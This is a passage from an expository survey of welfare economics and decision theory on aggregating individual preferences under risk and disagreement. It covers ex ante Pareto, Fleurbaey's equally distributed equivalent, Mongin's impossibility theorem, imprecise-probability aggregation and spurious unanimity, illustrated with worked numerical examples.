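A second exception concerns who is deciding. If Adam and Bill were adults and both asked for the risky medicine, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would still doubt that autonomy obliges Teresa to provide it, because the resource is hers. An agent appointed by Adam and Bill to pursue their expected interests might well have to do as they asked. The distinction also matters for public health. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49, judging that for each woman the expected costs modestly exceeded the expected benefits. But screening would have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that a doctor acting as a woman's agent shouldn't advise her to do something whose expected costs to her exceed its expected benefits. They think public officials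 also have a duty of distributive justice, and shouldn't treat a marginal expected benefit to everyone as enough.

It can even be unclear whether everyone expects to gain, because the answer can depend on how the people are described. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* describes a doctor with one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. The doctor can give the whole dose to whichever patient arrived first, which is worth 10 to her, or split it, which is worth 4 to each. The doctor has heard that one patient is already waiting but doesn't know which. Alice and Belinda can each expect 5 if the dose goes to the first to arrive and 4 if it is split, so not splitting it seems better for both. But the same two people can also be described as "the first to arrive" and "the second to arrive". Under those descriptions, they can expect 10 and 0 if the dose isn't split, so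 the second to arrive would do better with the split.

The paper considers two repairs. The first counts one policy as better than another whenever some way of describing the people makes it better for all of them. This turns ex ante Pareto into a rule for maximising the sum of expected utilities, because one can nearly always construct descriptions that divide the total equally, so only its size matters. The paper's preferred repair is to require unanimity under every description, which makes the principle much narrower. This removes the conflict over m, because "whoever ends up worse off" expects 9 from m and 25 from m′, so m is no longer better for everyone under every description. When everyone shares the same fate in each state, however, descriptions make no difference, and unanimous expectations still settle which policy is better.

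### Fleurbaey's rule for shared risks

The sum of square roots can go against unanimous expectations even when everyone gets the same outcome. Suppose A and B can either have 36 each for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of giving them 100 each or nothing. Both expect 50 from the gamble, and neither of its outcomes is unequal, yet it scores ½ × 20 = 10 while the certain option scores 12. The same rule would rank the gamble lower even for a castaway alone on an island. Adler and Sanchirico think some readers may accept this as justified paternalism, and they point out to the others that not every rule favouring equality adds this extra caution.

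Fleurbaey's solution uses the equally distributed equivalent of an outcome. This is the utility level e that would make an outcome exactly as good if every component had it. For the sum of square roots with two components,

e(a, b) = ((√a + √b) / 2)².

For (9, 81) this gives 6² = 36, and for (25, 64) it gives 6.5² = 42.25. The more unequal the outcome, the further e falls below the average. Fleurbaey's rule, the expected equally distributed equivalent, computes e in each state and averages the results. It scores m at 36 and m′ at 42.25, because each has the same e in both states. The shared gamble now scores ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50, so it ranks above 36 for certain, which matches the ranking on each component.

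Fleurbaey proved that three conditions lead to this rule:

- *Dominance*: the whole obeys statewise dominance.
- *Pareto for equal risk*: if all components have the same utility as each other in every state, the whole prefers whichever prospect they all expect more from.
- *Pareto for no risk*: if one certain outcome is better for everyone than another, the whole prefers it.

A whole that satisfies these conditions must prefer any prospect with a higher expected e. If its preferences are also continuous, it ranks all prospects by expected e. To see why, we can take any prospect and give every component in each state the equally distributed equivalent of that state's outcome. By dominance, the new prospect is as good as the old one. All the components now face the same gamble, so by the second condition the whole ranks it by their shared expected utility, which is the expected value of e.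 That the whole maximises an expected value follows from how the components treat risk and is not an assumption of the theorem.

How far the rule respects unanimity depends on the form of e. With square roots, the rule is guaranteed to follow unanimous expectations only when the risks are shared or the outcomes are certain. Another form weights utilities by rank, for example e = (3 × lower utility + higher utility) / 4, which gives 27 for m and 34.75 for m′. Fleurbaey showed that rank-weighted rules also follow unanimous expectations when some components are much better off than others, provided that no two components swap ranks between states within either prospect. A and B do swap ranks under m, so the theorem does not rule out overriding their unanimous expectations.

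The rule gives awkward results when only part of the group faces a risk. Suppose B has 36 for certain, and A can take either 36 for certain or an even chance of 81 or nothing. The gamble gives A an expected 40.5 and doesn't affect B. But with square roots the gamble scores 32.6 and the safe option 36, so the rule ranks the gamble lower. If B had nothing instead of 36, the gamble would rank higher, by about 10.1 to 9. Fleurbaey notes that in practice the people who face no risk at all are the dead, so which risks the living ought to take could depend on the utility of past generations. Leaving out the dead makes the evaluation depend on when it is done.

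Fleurbaey also proved that this drawback is hard to avoid. If the overall evaluation satisfies dominance and respects unanimity within any subgroup that shares a risk while everyone else faces none, it must rank prospects by a weighted sum, which rules out any concern for equality. He calls this a serious challenge to his approach. In partial defence, he says it is reasonable to worry about a gamble that could leave people worse off than their ancestors, and compares this worry to principles of sustainability.

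### Risks that strike few people badly

Adler and Sanchirico favour the ex post approach mainly because the ex ante approach leads to inconsistent plans, as when the mother keeps tossing her coin. In their version, the prize starts at 100 units of utility and each extra toss reduces it by one, yet under a simple ex ante rule it is still better to keep tossing until only 2 units are left.

In practice the two approaches differ most over dangers that threaten many people but harm few of them, such as terrorist attacks, epidemics and tainted meat. Suppose 100 people each have a utility of 100, and a disease will strike exactly one of them at random and reduce that person's utility to zero. Each person's expected utility is 99, so an ex ante planner would take at most 1 unit from each for prevention. Under Fleurbaey's rule with square roots, the equally distributed equivalent is (99 × 10 / 100)²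 = 98.01, so prevention is worth up to 1.99 units per person. Adler and Sanchirico take a similar case from Daniel Markovits, a choice between vaccinating everyone and quarantining those who fall ill. Quarantine may mean a smaller expected loss for each person, but it concentrates the harm on a few, so an ex post planner might insist on vaccination.

Favoring an even spread of harm can also lead to the unsettling choice of a hazard that might kill everyone. Suppose one hazard will certainly kill one of two people, and another has an even chance of killing both or neither. If life has utility 1 and death 0, Fleurbaey's rule with square roots gives the first hazard a score of 0.25 and the second 0.5, so it ranks the second higher. Ralph Keeney, who studied public risks, noted in 1980 that many people have the opposite preference and want to avoid catastrophes. Fleurbaey suspects they really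 fear that a catastrophe would endanger later generations, whom his framework already includes. That seems doubtful when an accident involves only two people, and some may still find the double death worse.

### Four prospects, three rules

In 1997, Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule called min-of-means that values both equal chances and equal outcomes. It computes the weighted average of the utilities under several sets of weights and keeps the lowest average. Each set gives a weight to each component in each state, and the weights in a set sum to 1. In Mongin and Pivato's example, the first set gives A weights of 0.3 on heads and 0.4 on tails, and gives B weights of 0.2 on heads and 0.1 on tails. The other three sets swap the states, the components, or both.

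The table compares this rule with the quadratic rule for expected utilities (with λ = ½) and with Fleurbaey's rule using square roots. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| Prospect | Quadratic, ex ante | Fleurbaey's rule | Min-of-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure equality: both get ½ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared gamble: both get 1 or both get 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fair lottery: one gets 1, the other 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
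| Fixed inequality: A gets 1, B gets 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

The quadratic rule ranks the first three prospects equally, since it ignores final inequality. Fleurbaey's rule takes account of the inequality that the lottery will produce but gives no weight to the lottery's equal chances. By Fleurbaey's definition, the rule must rank sure equality and the shared gamble equally, since e(1, 1) = 1 and e(0, 0) = 0, although Mongin and Pivato say that it ranks sure equality higher. Fleurbaey left the problem of making fair chances an explicit part of the evaluation to future research, and *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) takes it up.

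Min-of-means ranks the lottery between equality and fixed inequality, as many people would. But Fleurbaey complains that compromises of this kind combine the drawbacks of both approaches, and this one does. If the lottery's prize shrinks to 0.9, the lottery scores 0.36 and still beats fixed inequality, although its outcome is now worse in both states. If sure equality gives each component only 0.45, it still beats the original lottery, which scores 0.4, although each component's expected value under the lottery is 0.5. Changing the weights would not help, because any continuous, impartial rule that ranks the lottery strictly above fixed inequality will still do so when the prize is slightly smaller, which violates statewise dominance. If the rule also ranks sure equality strictly above the lottery, it will still do so when the guaranteed amount is slightly smaller, which violates ex ante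 Pareto.

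## The impossibility theorem for components with different beliefs

A whole that gives no weight to equality can still conflict with its components if they disagree about the odds. Suppose again that Mara puts the chance of a wet season at three in four, while Jonas puts it at one in four. A neighbour offers Mara one of two gifts, neither of which matters to Jonas. The first is worth 10 to her in a wet season and nothing in a dry one. The second is worth 6 whatever the weather. Mara expects 7.5 from the first gift, so she prefers it, and ex ante Pareto requires the partnership to prefer it too. If the partnership maximises expected utility, it must then put the chance of a wet season above 60%. If the second gift were worth 7.4, that chance would have to be above 74%, and if it were worth 7.6, below 76%. Only Mara's own 75% satisfies ex ante Pareto whatever the second gift is worth.

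By the same reasoning, the partnership would have to put the chance of rain at 25% to follow Jonas's preferences about gifts that matter only to him. It has only one probability for rain, so it must go against one of the owners, even on a matter that affects nobody else.

### What the theorem assumes

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved an early general version of this conflict. They studied procedures that form a group's beliefs from its members' beliefs alone, and its values from its members' values alone. If such a procedure adopts any belief all the members share, and its choices are always Pareto optimal, then it must copy the beliefs of one member.

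Perhaps the trouble comes from keeping beliefs and values apart. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, ruled out that explanation by assuming nothing about where the whole gets its beliefs. For two components, A and B, his theorem has four premises:

1. A and B each maximise subjective expected utility.
2. So does the whole, using some probabilities of its own.
3. The whole obeys ex ante Pareto, and is indifferent whenever A and B both are.
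4. There is at least one pair of outcomes that A and B rank the same way (*minimal agreement*).

It follows that if A and B have different utility functions, they must have the same probabilities. Utility functions that differ only in their unit and zero point count as the same here.

Minimal agreement looks like a formality, but the theorem fails without it. Suppose A and B want exactly opposite things, so that anything worth 1 to A is worth −1 to B. A gives state 1 a probability of 0.5 and B gives it 0.4. Now take a whole that has A's utility function but gives state 1 a probability of 0.6. Its expected utility for any prospect equals twice A's plus B's. For a prospect worth x to A in state 1 and y in state 2, for instance,

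2(0.5x + 0.5y) − (0.4x + 0.6y) = 0.6x + 0.4y.

So the whole maximises expected utility and obeys ex ante Pareto, although A and B differ in both beliefs and values. Mongin and Pivato require A and B to agree only about some pair of prospects. That doesn't exclude this case, because the two opponents would both accept a bet in which A gets 1 in state 1 and −0.8 in state 2. To exclude it, A and B have to agree about outcomes.

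Mongin's later paper *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows how the result depends on the strength of the Pareto condition. Suppose A and B have different probabilities, and utilities that are neither the same nor exactly opposed. If the whole only has to be indifferent when both A and B are, its preferences must match those of one component or exactly reverse them. If it only has to follow strict preferences that A and B share, it must copy one of them, which economists call a dictator. Full ex ante Pareto rules out even a dictator, because it requires the whole to side with the other component when only the dictator is indifferent, and a copy of the dictator would be indifferent too.

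### Four terms against two

The proof starts as Harsanyi's does. Given the Pareto conditions, the whole's value for any prospect must be a weighted sum of the components' expected utilities, with positive weights a and b. Suppose there are two states and a prospect gives outcome x in state 1 and outcome y in state 2. Let p_A, p_B and q be the probabilities that A, B and the whole give to state 1. With the zero points set so that some outcome o is worth 0 to everyone,

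qW(x) + (1 − q)W(y) = a·p_A·u_A(x) + a(1 − p_A)u_A(y) + b·p_B·u_B(x) + b(1 − p_B)u_B(y).

The left side has two terms and the right side has four, and the sides must match for every x and y. Mongin and Pivato note that this could happen if one component has no weight, so that two of the four terms vanish, or if the four terms share a factor, so that they combine into two.

A little algebra, adapted from Mongin's proof, confirms this. If y is the outcome o, the terms for state 2 disappear:

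qW(x) = a·p_A·u_A(x) + b·p_B·u_B(x).

If the prospect gives x in both states, the probabilities drop out:

W(x) = a·u_A(x) + b·u_B(x).

Multiplying the second equation by q and subtracting the first gives

a(q − p_A)u_A(x) + b(q − p_B)u_B(x) = 0 for every outcome x.

If neither utility function is a multiple of the other, this can hold for every outcome only if both coefficients are 0. Since a and b are positive, q must equal both p_A and p_B.

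The same equation covers the two cases that do work. If A and B share their beliefs, the whole can adopt them, both coefficients vanish, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum. If instead they share a utility function, it factors out and leaves

q = (a·p_A + b·p_B) / (a + b).

The whole's probability is then a weighted average of the components' probabilities, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool. If Mara and Jonas wanted the same things and had weights of 1 and 2, the partnership's probability of a wet season would be (¾ + 2 × ¼) / 3, or about 42%. Harsanyi's theorem and linear pooling usually appear in separate literatures, but both are special cases of one equation.

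With three or more components there are other solutions. Suppose a third component, C, has a utility that always equals the sum of A's and B's, and the probability of state 1 is 0.3 according to A, 0.4 according to B and 0.7 according to C. With weights of 1, 2 and 1, a whole that gives state 1 a probability of 0.5 satisfies every premise, although no two components agree on the probability. This solution depends on C having no interests of its own. Mongin proved that if no component's utility is a combination of the others', full ex ante Pareto again requires all components to have the same probabilities. This condition on utilities seems mild for people, who usually have some concern that nobody else has.

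### Weaker rationality for the whole

If beliefs differ, at least one premise must be dropped. Many economists would drop ex ante Pareto, because it counts "spurious unanimity", in which components agree only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. Others would relax the standard of rationality, since a group does not always have to behave like a single rational person. But in Mongin's main example the whole is a person, an insurer who asks a panel of experts to rank policies and combines their rankings into one. It would be odd to require the experts to follow expected utility theory and exempt the insurer.

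Savage's sure-thing principle is an obvious assumption to weaken. Many people violate it, and decision theorists have developed theories without it. In *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, Zuber (2015) examined a broad class of these theories, in which preferences are complete and transitive, obey statewise dominance, and follow expected utility when the odds are known. He assumed that for each component there is a pair of outcomes that only that component cares about, as with the neighbour's gifts. He proved that, under ex ante Pareto, components with such preferences can form a whole of the same kind only if they all maximise subjective expected utility and share the same beliefs.

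The proof develops an idea of Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin. Utilities are arranged in a table with one row for each component and one column for each state. Under ex ante Pareto, a row matters only through the overall value that its component puts on it, so trade-offs within the row cannot depend on the other rows. Statewise dominance has the same effect on the columns. Together, these restrictions force the whole to rank tables by a sum with one term for each cell. Any column that is the same in two tables then cancels out of the comparison, as the sure-thing principle requires. Ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance therefore imply the sure-thing principle, so dropping it as a separate assumption does not avoid the impossibility.

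Zuber's result is in one way worse than Mongin's, because components that don't maximize expected utility cause problems even if they share the same beliefs. For example, A and B might both think the probability of state 1 could be anything from ¼ to ¾, and both judge a prospect by its lowest expected utility over that range.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| f: A | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
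| f: B | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| **f: A + B** | 10 | 10 | |
| g: A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| g: B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **g: A + B** | 6 | 6 | |

Components A and B both prefer g to f, so ex ante Pareto ranks g higher. But if the whole gives them equal weight, the outcome of f is better in both states. Each component prefers g because it assigns enough probability to a state in which f is bad for it, but these are different states and only one can occur.

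Giving up statewise dominance as well would remove the conflict, but it would sometimes mean choosing an option that is certain to turn out worse. Diamond's supporters accept this for the sake of fair chances, though a difference of opinion about the weather seems a weaker reason to do so.

### Letting the ranking of outcomes depend on the state

The proof also uses Savage's assumption of state independence. Mongin points out that the assumption fails in ordinary cases. People buying life insurance, for example, value money differently depending on whether they will be alive.

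Without this assumption, the whole can add up the components' expected utilities, and the conflict disappears. Suppose Mara and Jonas have weights of 1 and 2 and keep their own probabilities. In a wet season, the partnership counts Mara's utility at ¾ and Jonas's at 2 × ¼ = ½. In a dry season, it counts hers at ¼ and his at 2 × ¾ = 1½. Beans score ¾ × 12 + ½ × 2 = 10 for the wet season and ¼ × 4 + 1½ × 10 = 16 for the dry one. The total is 26, the same as the weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities. But if the partnership received a basket of fruit worth 1 to either owner, its total would be higher if Mara got the fruit in a wet season and Jonas got it in a dry one.

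Another drawback is that the partnership no longer has identifiable beliefs. It can be described as giving a wet season a 50% chance and weighting Mara's and Jonas's utilities by 1½ and 1 when it is wet. It can equally be described as giving a wet season a 10% chance and using weights of 7½ and 5. If the dry-season weights are adjusted to match, both descriptions rank all prospects the same way. Mongin concludes that removing the paradox in this way also gives up Bayesianism, the view that rational agents have definite subjective probabilities.

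Some theories let the value of outcomes vary with the state and still recover definite probabilities. In a system that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed in 1983, the agent also reports what it would prefer if the states had given probabilities. These hypothetical preferences reveal how it values outcomes in each state, and its actual preferences then reveal its beliefs. Mongin applied the system to two components and found that most of the conflict returns, because for each state, A and B must either give it the same probability or value outcomes in it the same way. With more components, the negative results need stronger assumptions, so he doesn't regard the paradox as fully restored. He also doubts that people can make sense of what they would prefer if they held different beliefs.

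### Ranking only what every plausible probability supports

Savage's axioms also require preferences to be complete, so they exclude an agent who is too unsure of the odds to compare two prospects. In Truman Bewley's model of such an agent, the agent has a set P of probability distributions that it considers plausible, and it prefers one prospect to another only if the first has a higher expected utility under every distribution in P. If each prospect has the higher expected utility under some distribution in P, the agent has no preference between them.

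Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, found out when preferences of this kind can be combined. Like Zuber, they assumed that each component has a pair of outcomes that only it cares about. They proved that the whole obeys ex ante Pareto, applied to these incomplete preferences, exactly when

W = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ and P₀ ⊆ ⋂ Pᵢ,

where the weights θᵢ are zero or positive and not all zero, γ is a constant, P₀ is the whole's set of distributions, and the intersection runs over every component with a positive weight. The whole must add utilities as Harsanyi prescribed, and may use only those probabilities that all the components with any weight consider plausible. In their example, the French government puts the probability of 4°C of global warming under some policy at 10–50%, and the British government puts it at 40–60%. If the European Commission wants to respect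 both governments, it must stay within 40–50%.

The example of the neighbour's gifts again shows why. Suppose Mara now puts the chance of a wet season at 40–80%, and the partnership regards 30% as plausible. A gift worth 10 to Mara in a wet season and nothing otherwise has an expected value of at least 4 to her, so she prefers it to a certain gift worth 3.5. Jonas doesn't care which gift they get. The partnership should therefore agree with Mara, but at 30% the uncertain gift has an expected value of only 3. So the partnership has to drop 30% from its set of plausible probabilities or give Mara no weight.

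If Jonas's range is 20–50%, the partnership can use 40–50%, which may be narrow enough for a decision. With weights of 1 and 2, beans are worth 16 in a wet season and 24 in a dry one, while barley is worth 20 and 16. Beans have the higher expected total whenever the chance of a wet season is below two in three. The whole 40–50% range is below that, so the partnership sows beans. It could not have ranked the two crops using Mara's full range.

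This improves on the original theorem because people with different beliefs can all have positive weight. But if their sets have no distribution in common, somebody must have a weight of zero. Danan and colleagues proved that when every component has a single probability distribution, the whole must have one too, so if two such components disagree, one of them must again be a dictator. The rule also rewards certainty. If Mara replaced her range with exactly 45%, the partnership would have to adopt 45% or ignore her, however little evidence she had for it.

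Danan and colleagues also cover components with complete but cautious preferences, like A and B in the table. They apply ex ante Pareto only to a component's rankings that hold under every distribution that component considers plausible. A prefers g to f because g has the better worst case, but at even odds f is worth 5 to A and g only 3. The principle therefore doesn't require the whole to choose g. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, adopts this version for a social planner, whose beliefs must again lie in the intersection of the belief sets of some of the individuals.

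### When beliefs are nearly the same

Bewley's model treats a distribution as either plausible or not, although most people would say plausibility comes in degrees. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) allowed for degrees of plausibility and found that the conflict gets worse.

In his model, which comes from José Heleno Faro, each agent has a function c that assigns every probability distribution p a number from zero to infinity. The most plausible distributions have c(p) = 0, and less plausible ones have higher values. The agent considers f at least as good as g if

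E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p,

where E_p is the expected value under p. So f may do worse than g under p, but by no more than c(p), and the less plausible p is, the larger the shortfall that the agent tolerates. If c takes only the values zero and infinity, this is Bewley's model.

Nakamura kept the assumption that each component has some concern of its own. Ex ante Pareto then implies that there are weights αᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant β such that

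u₀ = α₁u₁ + … + αₙuₙ + β and c₀(p) ≥ maxᵢ αᵢcᵢ(p) for every p.

The whole adds utilities, and it can't treat any distribution as more plausible than a component with a positive weight does, once that component's cᵢ is scaled by its weight. By definition, the whole's function c₀ must equal zero somewhere. Wherever it does, cᵢ must also be zero for every component with a positive weight. These components must therefore all share at least one *most* plausible distribution, and finding each other's views fairly plausible isn't enough.

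A very small difference can therefore exclude someone. Write p for the probability of a wet season, and suppose Mara's best guess is 50% and Jonas's is 51%:

c_M(p) = 100(p − 0.50)² and c_J(p) = 100(p − 0.51)².

Each considers the other's best guess almost as plausible as their own, with a c of only 0.01, but no p makes both c functions zero. Suppose the partnership settles on 50%, and someone offers Jonas a bet that wins him 0.99 in a wet season and loses him 1.01 in a dry one. At 50% the bet has an expected value of −0.01, which Jonas just tolerates. He also tolerates its expected value at every other probability, so he considers the bet at least as good as no bet. Mara is unaffected. Ex ante Pareto therefore requires the partnership to agree with Jonas, but it can't, because it tolerates no expected loss at 50%. If it chose 51%, a bet for Mara would cause the same problem, so it has to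 give one of them a weight of zero.

Nakamura's proof constructs a bet of this kind whenever c₀(p) is too low for some p. It assumes that utilities have no upper or lower limit, so that the stakes can be as large as necessary. If the stakes are limited, the proof cannot guarantee such a bet. Bewley's model doesn't require this assumption.

Nakamura cites a parallel result by Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki about betting between traders whose preferences are a complete version of those in his model. When the traders as a group face no risk, they can reach a Pareto-optimal allocation without betting against each other only if they share a most plausible distribution. Otherwise, some bet between them looks good to both sides.

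The model's preferences need not be transitive. Under some p with c(p) = 1, f could fall short of g by 0.8 and g could fall short of h by 0.8. The agent tolerates each shortfall but not the combined 1.6, so it may consider f at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, but not f at least as good as h. One might therefore suspect that the model is responsible for the impossibility. Nakamura replies that a model has to give up transitivity or the independence axiom to represent degrees of plausibility, and that within this class of preferences, keeping either one leads back to Bewley's model. Requiring the whole to be transitive wouldn't avoid the impossibility either, because he proved that the whole could then use only distributions that every component with a positive weight considers most plausible.

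The result doesn't need the full strength of ex ante Pareto either, because Nakamura derived the same formulas from two weaker principles. The first is that the whole must follow the components when they all agree about outcomes that are certain. The second is that it must follow a single component about prospects that affect nobody else, such as the color of that person's shirt. If Mara and Jonas share no most plausible distribution, a partnership with preferences of this kind that gives both of them weight and respects their agreement about outcomes will sometimes have to overrule one of them about a bet that doesn't affect the other.

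## Spurious unanimity

Two components can want the same option because each expects it to turn out in a way that the other thinks unlikely. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, A gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.4. They can accept a prospect g or keep the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In state 1, g is worth 20 to A and −10 to B, and in state 2 these values are reversed. The table also shows a variant, h, in which the loss is 25 instead of 10.

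| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected, by own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| g: A | 20 | −10 | 8 |
| g: B | −10 | 20 | 8 |
| **g: A + B** | 10 | 10 | |
| h: A | 20 | −25 | 2 |
| h: B | −25 | 20 | 2 |
| **h: A + B** | −5 | −5 | |

A expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 from g. B also expects 8, but because B thinks state 2 is more likely and gains if it occurs. They agree on g only because they disagree about both which state is more likely and which one they want. This is the spurious unanimity that leads many economists to reject ex ante Pareto. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) defines it as a shared preference without shared reasons.

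Mongin and Pivato think it dubious to apply ex ante Pareto to g. Yet only the reasons for choosing g look suspect here. The choice is good, because with equal weights g totals 10 in both states. A would still want g after adopting B's probabilities, since its expected value would be 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, and the same goes for B with A's probabilities. Both expect a gain under any shared probability for state 1 between ⅓ and ⅔, so their agreement on g doesn't depend on their disagreement about the odds.

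A gains on average from h only if state 1 has a probability above 5/9, and B only if it has one below 4/9, so no shared belief would make both of them accept h. Each still expects to gain 2 by their own beliefs, and ex ante Pareto therefore requires the whole to choose h. But the total is −5 in each state, so a whole that weights A and B equally must reject h, whatever probability it gives state 1. A whole with very unequal weights could accept h, for instance if it put state 1 at 0.6 and counted A more than three and a half times as heavily as B. It would then accept h because A's expected gain of 2 outweighed B's expected loss of 7, which has little to do with unanimity.

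The dividing line is a loss of 20, where the bet only moves utility from one component to the other and the equal-weighted total is 0 in either state. Two people make the same kind of bet when they stake shares of a cake on a fact they dispute. For losses between 20 and 30, both components rank taking the bet above declining it, even though it is certain to lower their total.

Even a small disagreement about probabilities can produce spurious unanimity. Suppose Mara puts the chance of a late frost at 30% and Jonas puts it at 20%. They also roll a fair die, whose result is independent of the weather. Mara gives the event "there is a frost or the die shows a one or a two" a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × ⅓, or about 53%, and Jonas gives it 0.2 + 0.8 × ⅓, or about 47%. Suppose each wants the whole harvest, and a contract gives it to Mara if the event occurs and to Jonas otherwise. Both will prefer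 this contract to its reverse. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory one can always construct such an event, provided that two components have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

### Mongin's argument

Mongin's main illustration is a bridge between L, a poor and traditional country, and T, which is modernising fast. Some people in L expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people from T that the old way of life will disappear, and they look forward to that. The others treasure the old way of life but expect only a little more convenience, because they think L is too small to interest T's businessmen. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as everybody in L agrees. Everybody does, but Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't base its case for funding on this agreement.

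His argument has three premises:

1. The whole needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The bare fact that the components prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The whole may draw only on the components' preferences and on their reasons for them.

Any reason the whole has must therefore come from the components' reasons. In L those reasons conflict, and under premise 3 the whole has no principle for deciding between them, so the components' agreement does not settle what the whole should favour. The whole may still favour the bridge, but only because it sides with one of the two groups.

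The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Mongin supports it with cases in which preferring something doesn't show that one should have it. A smoker may prefer to go on smoking although stopping would be better on the whole, and someone who prefers books to gymnastics should not necessarily read instead of exercising. But the usual defence of ex ante Pareto starts by denying premise 2. The economist Paul Samuelson formulated the principle as the demand that individual preferences "count". People who think it matters that others get what they want, whatever their reasons for wanting it, will accept that Mongin's argument is valid but reject this premise.

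Having conflicting reasons is also different from having no reason to choose. Both components gain from g whether A or B is right about the odds, so the whole has a good reason to choose g without deciding which of them is right. With h, one component gains 2 and the other loses 7, whichever of them is right. Premise 3 gives no way to weigh 7 against 2, but a whole that combines values at all needs weights anyway. Mongin's argument applies equally to g and h, and would leave the whole undecided about both. On these figures, only h counts against ex ante Pareto.

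Mongin also applies the argument to a case without uncertainty. In this second version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. A group of cynics welcomes the end of the traditional way of life but regrets the gains to the poor, because better-off poor people will demand more say in politics. A group of sentimentalists has the opposite preferences. Each group gives more weight to the effect it likes, so both support the bridge. Mongin again denies that their agreement has any authority.

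This extension seems too broad, since it would cover most compromises. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values apples twice as much as bananas and Bob the reverse, so she trades her banana for his apple. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar and bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time. Ann thinks this has a probability of ⅔ and Bill thinks ⅓. The algebra of the two trades is identical, with ⅔ and ⅓ standing for tastes in the first and probabilities in the second. But an onlooker has no reason to talk Alice and Bob out of their trade, because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas Ann's and Bill's probabilities cannot both be right. On this view, agreement is suspect only when it depends on incompatible beliefs, so the agreement between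 the cynics and sentimentalists about the bridge is acceptable.

### Authority over values and authority over facts

An older objection to ex ante Pareto is easy to confuse with Mongin's. As Mongin and Pivato state it, the objection is that the principle gives the components the final say on facts as well as values. The whole must take their utilities as given, since these are neither correct nor incorrect, but it can dispute their probabilities by pointing to evidence. Gilboa and colleagues quote a related remark by Robert Aumann, that it makes no sense to ask an expert what one's tastes should be, but one may well ask an expert about probabilities.

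The two objections apply to different cases. Suppose A and B both give state 1 a probability of 0.9, and a prospect is worth 10 to each of them in state 1 and −30 in state 2. Both expect 6. If good records show that state 1 occurs only half the time, each should expect −10, and the older objection allows the whole to refuse the prospect. Mongin's objection doesn't, because A and B agree on the odds and on which outcome is better. In the case of the cynics and the sentimentalists, Mongin's objection allows the whole to refuse and the older one doesn't, because the two groups do not dispute any facts.

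Both objections apply to h, but the older one assumes that the whole has better grounds for its probabilities than the components have for theirs. A whole with equal weights can reject h without better grounds, because the total is the same whatever the odds. Evidence about the odds would only show who is likely to lose.

The older objection is most convincing when the components are advisers. Howard Raiffa gave an example in 1968 that Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2008), in *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi*, reproduce. Two experts advise on two options and two states:

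| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert's probabilities | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| First expert: option 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| First expert: option 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second expert's probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Second expert: option 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second expert: option 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both experts recommend option 2. But if the decision maker averages their utilities, option 1 is worth 0.75 in each state and option 2 only 0.5. Raiffa would take option 1, knowing that both experts might think it the worse choice. He assumed he didn't have to worry about his organisation's viability or morale. Experts who only give advice have no complaint if the decision maker uses their information and ignores their conclusion, but A and B will be affected by the result.

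### Respect for judgment, and the right to bet

Components who bear the consequences can claim that their own judgment should govern what happens to them, even if it is mistaken. A planner who refuses h denies A and B something they both want, and may know no more about the two states than they do.

The planner has a good answer that requires no superior knowledge. Between them, A and B expect to gain 4 but will certainly lose 5. Each may be reasonable, and one may even be right about the odds, but a planner who acts on both judgments at once is relying on two probabilities that cannot both be accurate.

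Respect might also require telling each of them what the other thinks. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities are common knowledge between them, then the updated probabilities must be equal. If A and B differ only because they have seen different evidence, full disclosure should end the disagreement. If A moved to 0.5, h would have an expected value of −2.5 for A, who would turn it down. A disagreement that survives full disclosure must come from different starting probabilities, and in that case the appeal to respect still has some force.

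A second defence appeals to the freedom to make bets. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson once bet $100 on whether a pillow had a natural or an artificial filling. According to *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2012), each was 90% sure of being right. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and they split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expected to make 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = $55, but together they were certain to lose $50. If they enjoyed the bet enough to make up for that loss, the bet wasn't like h. Even if they didn't, few people would want to stop them.

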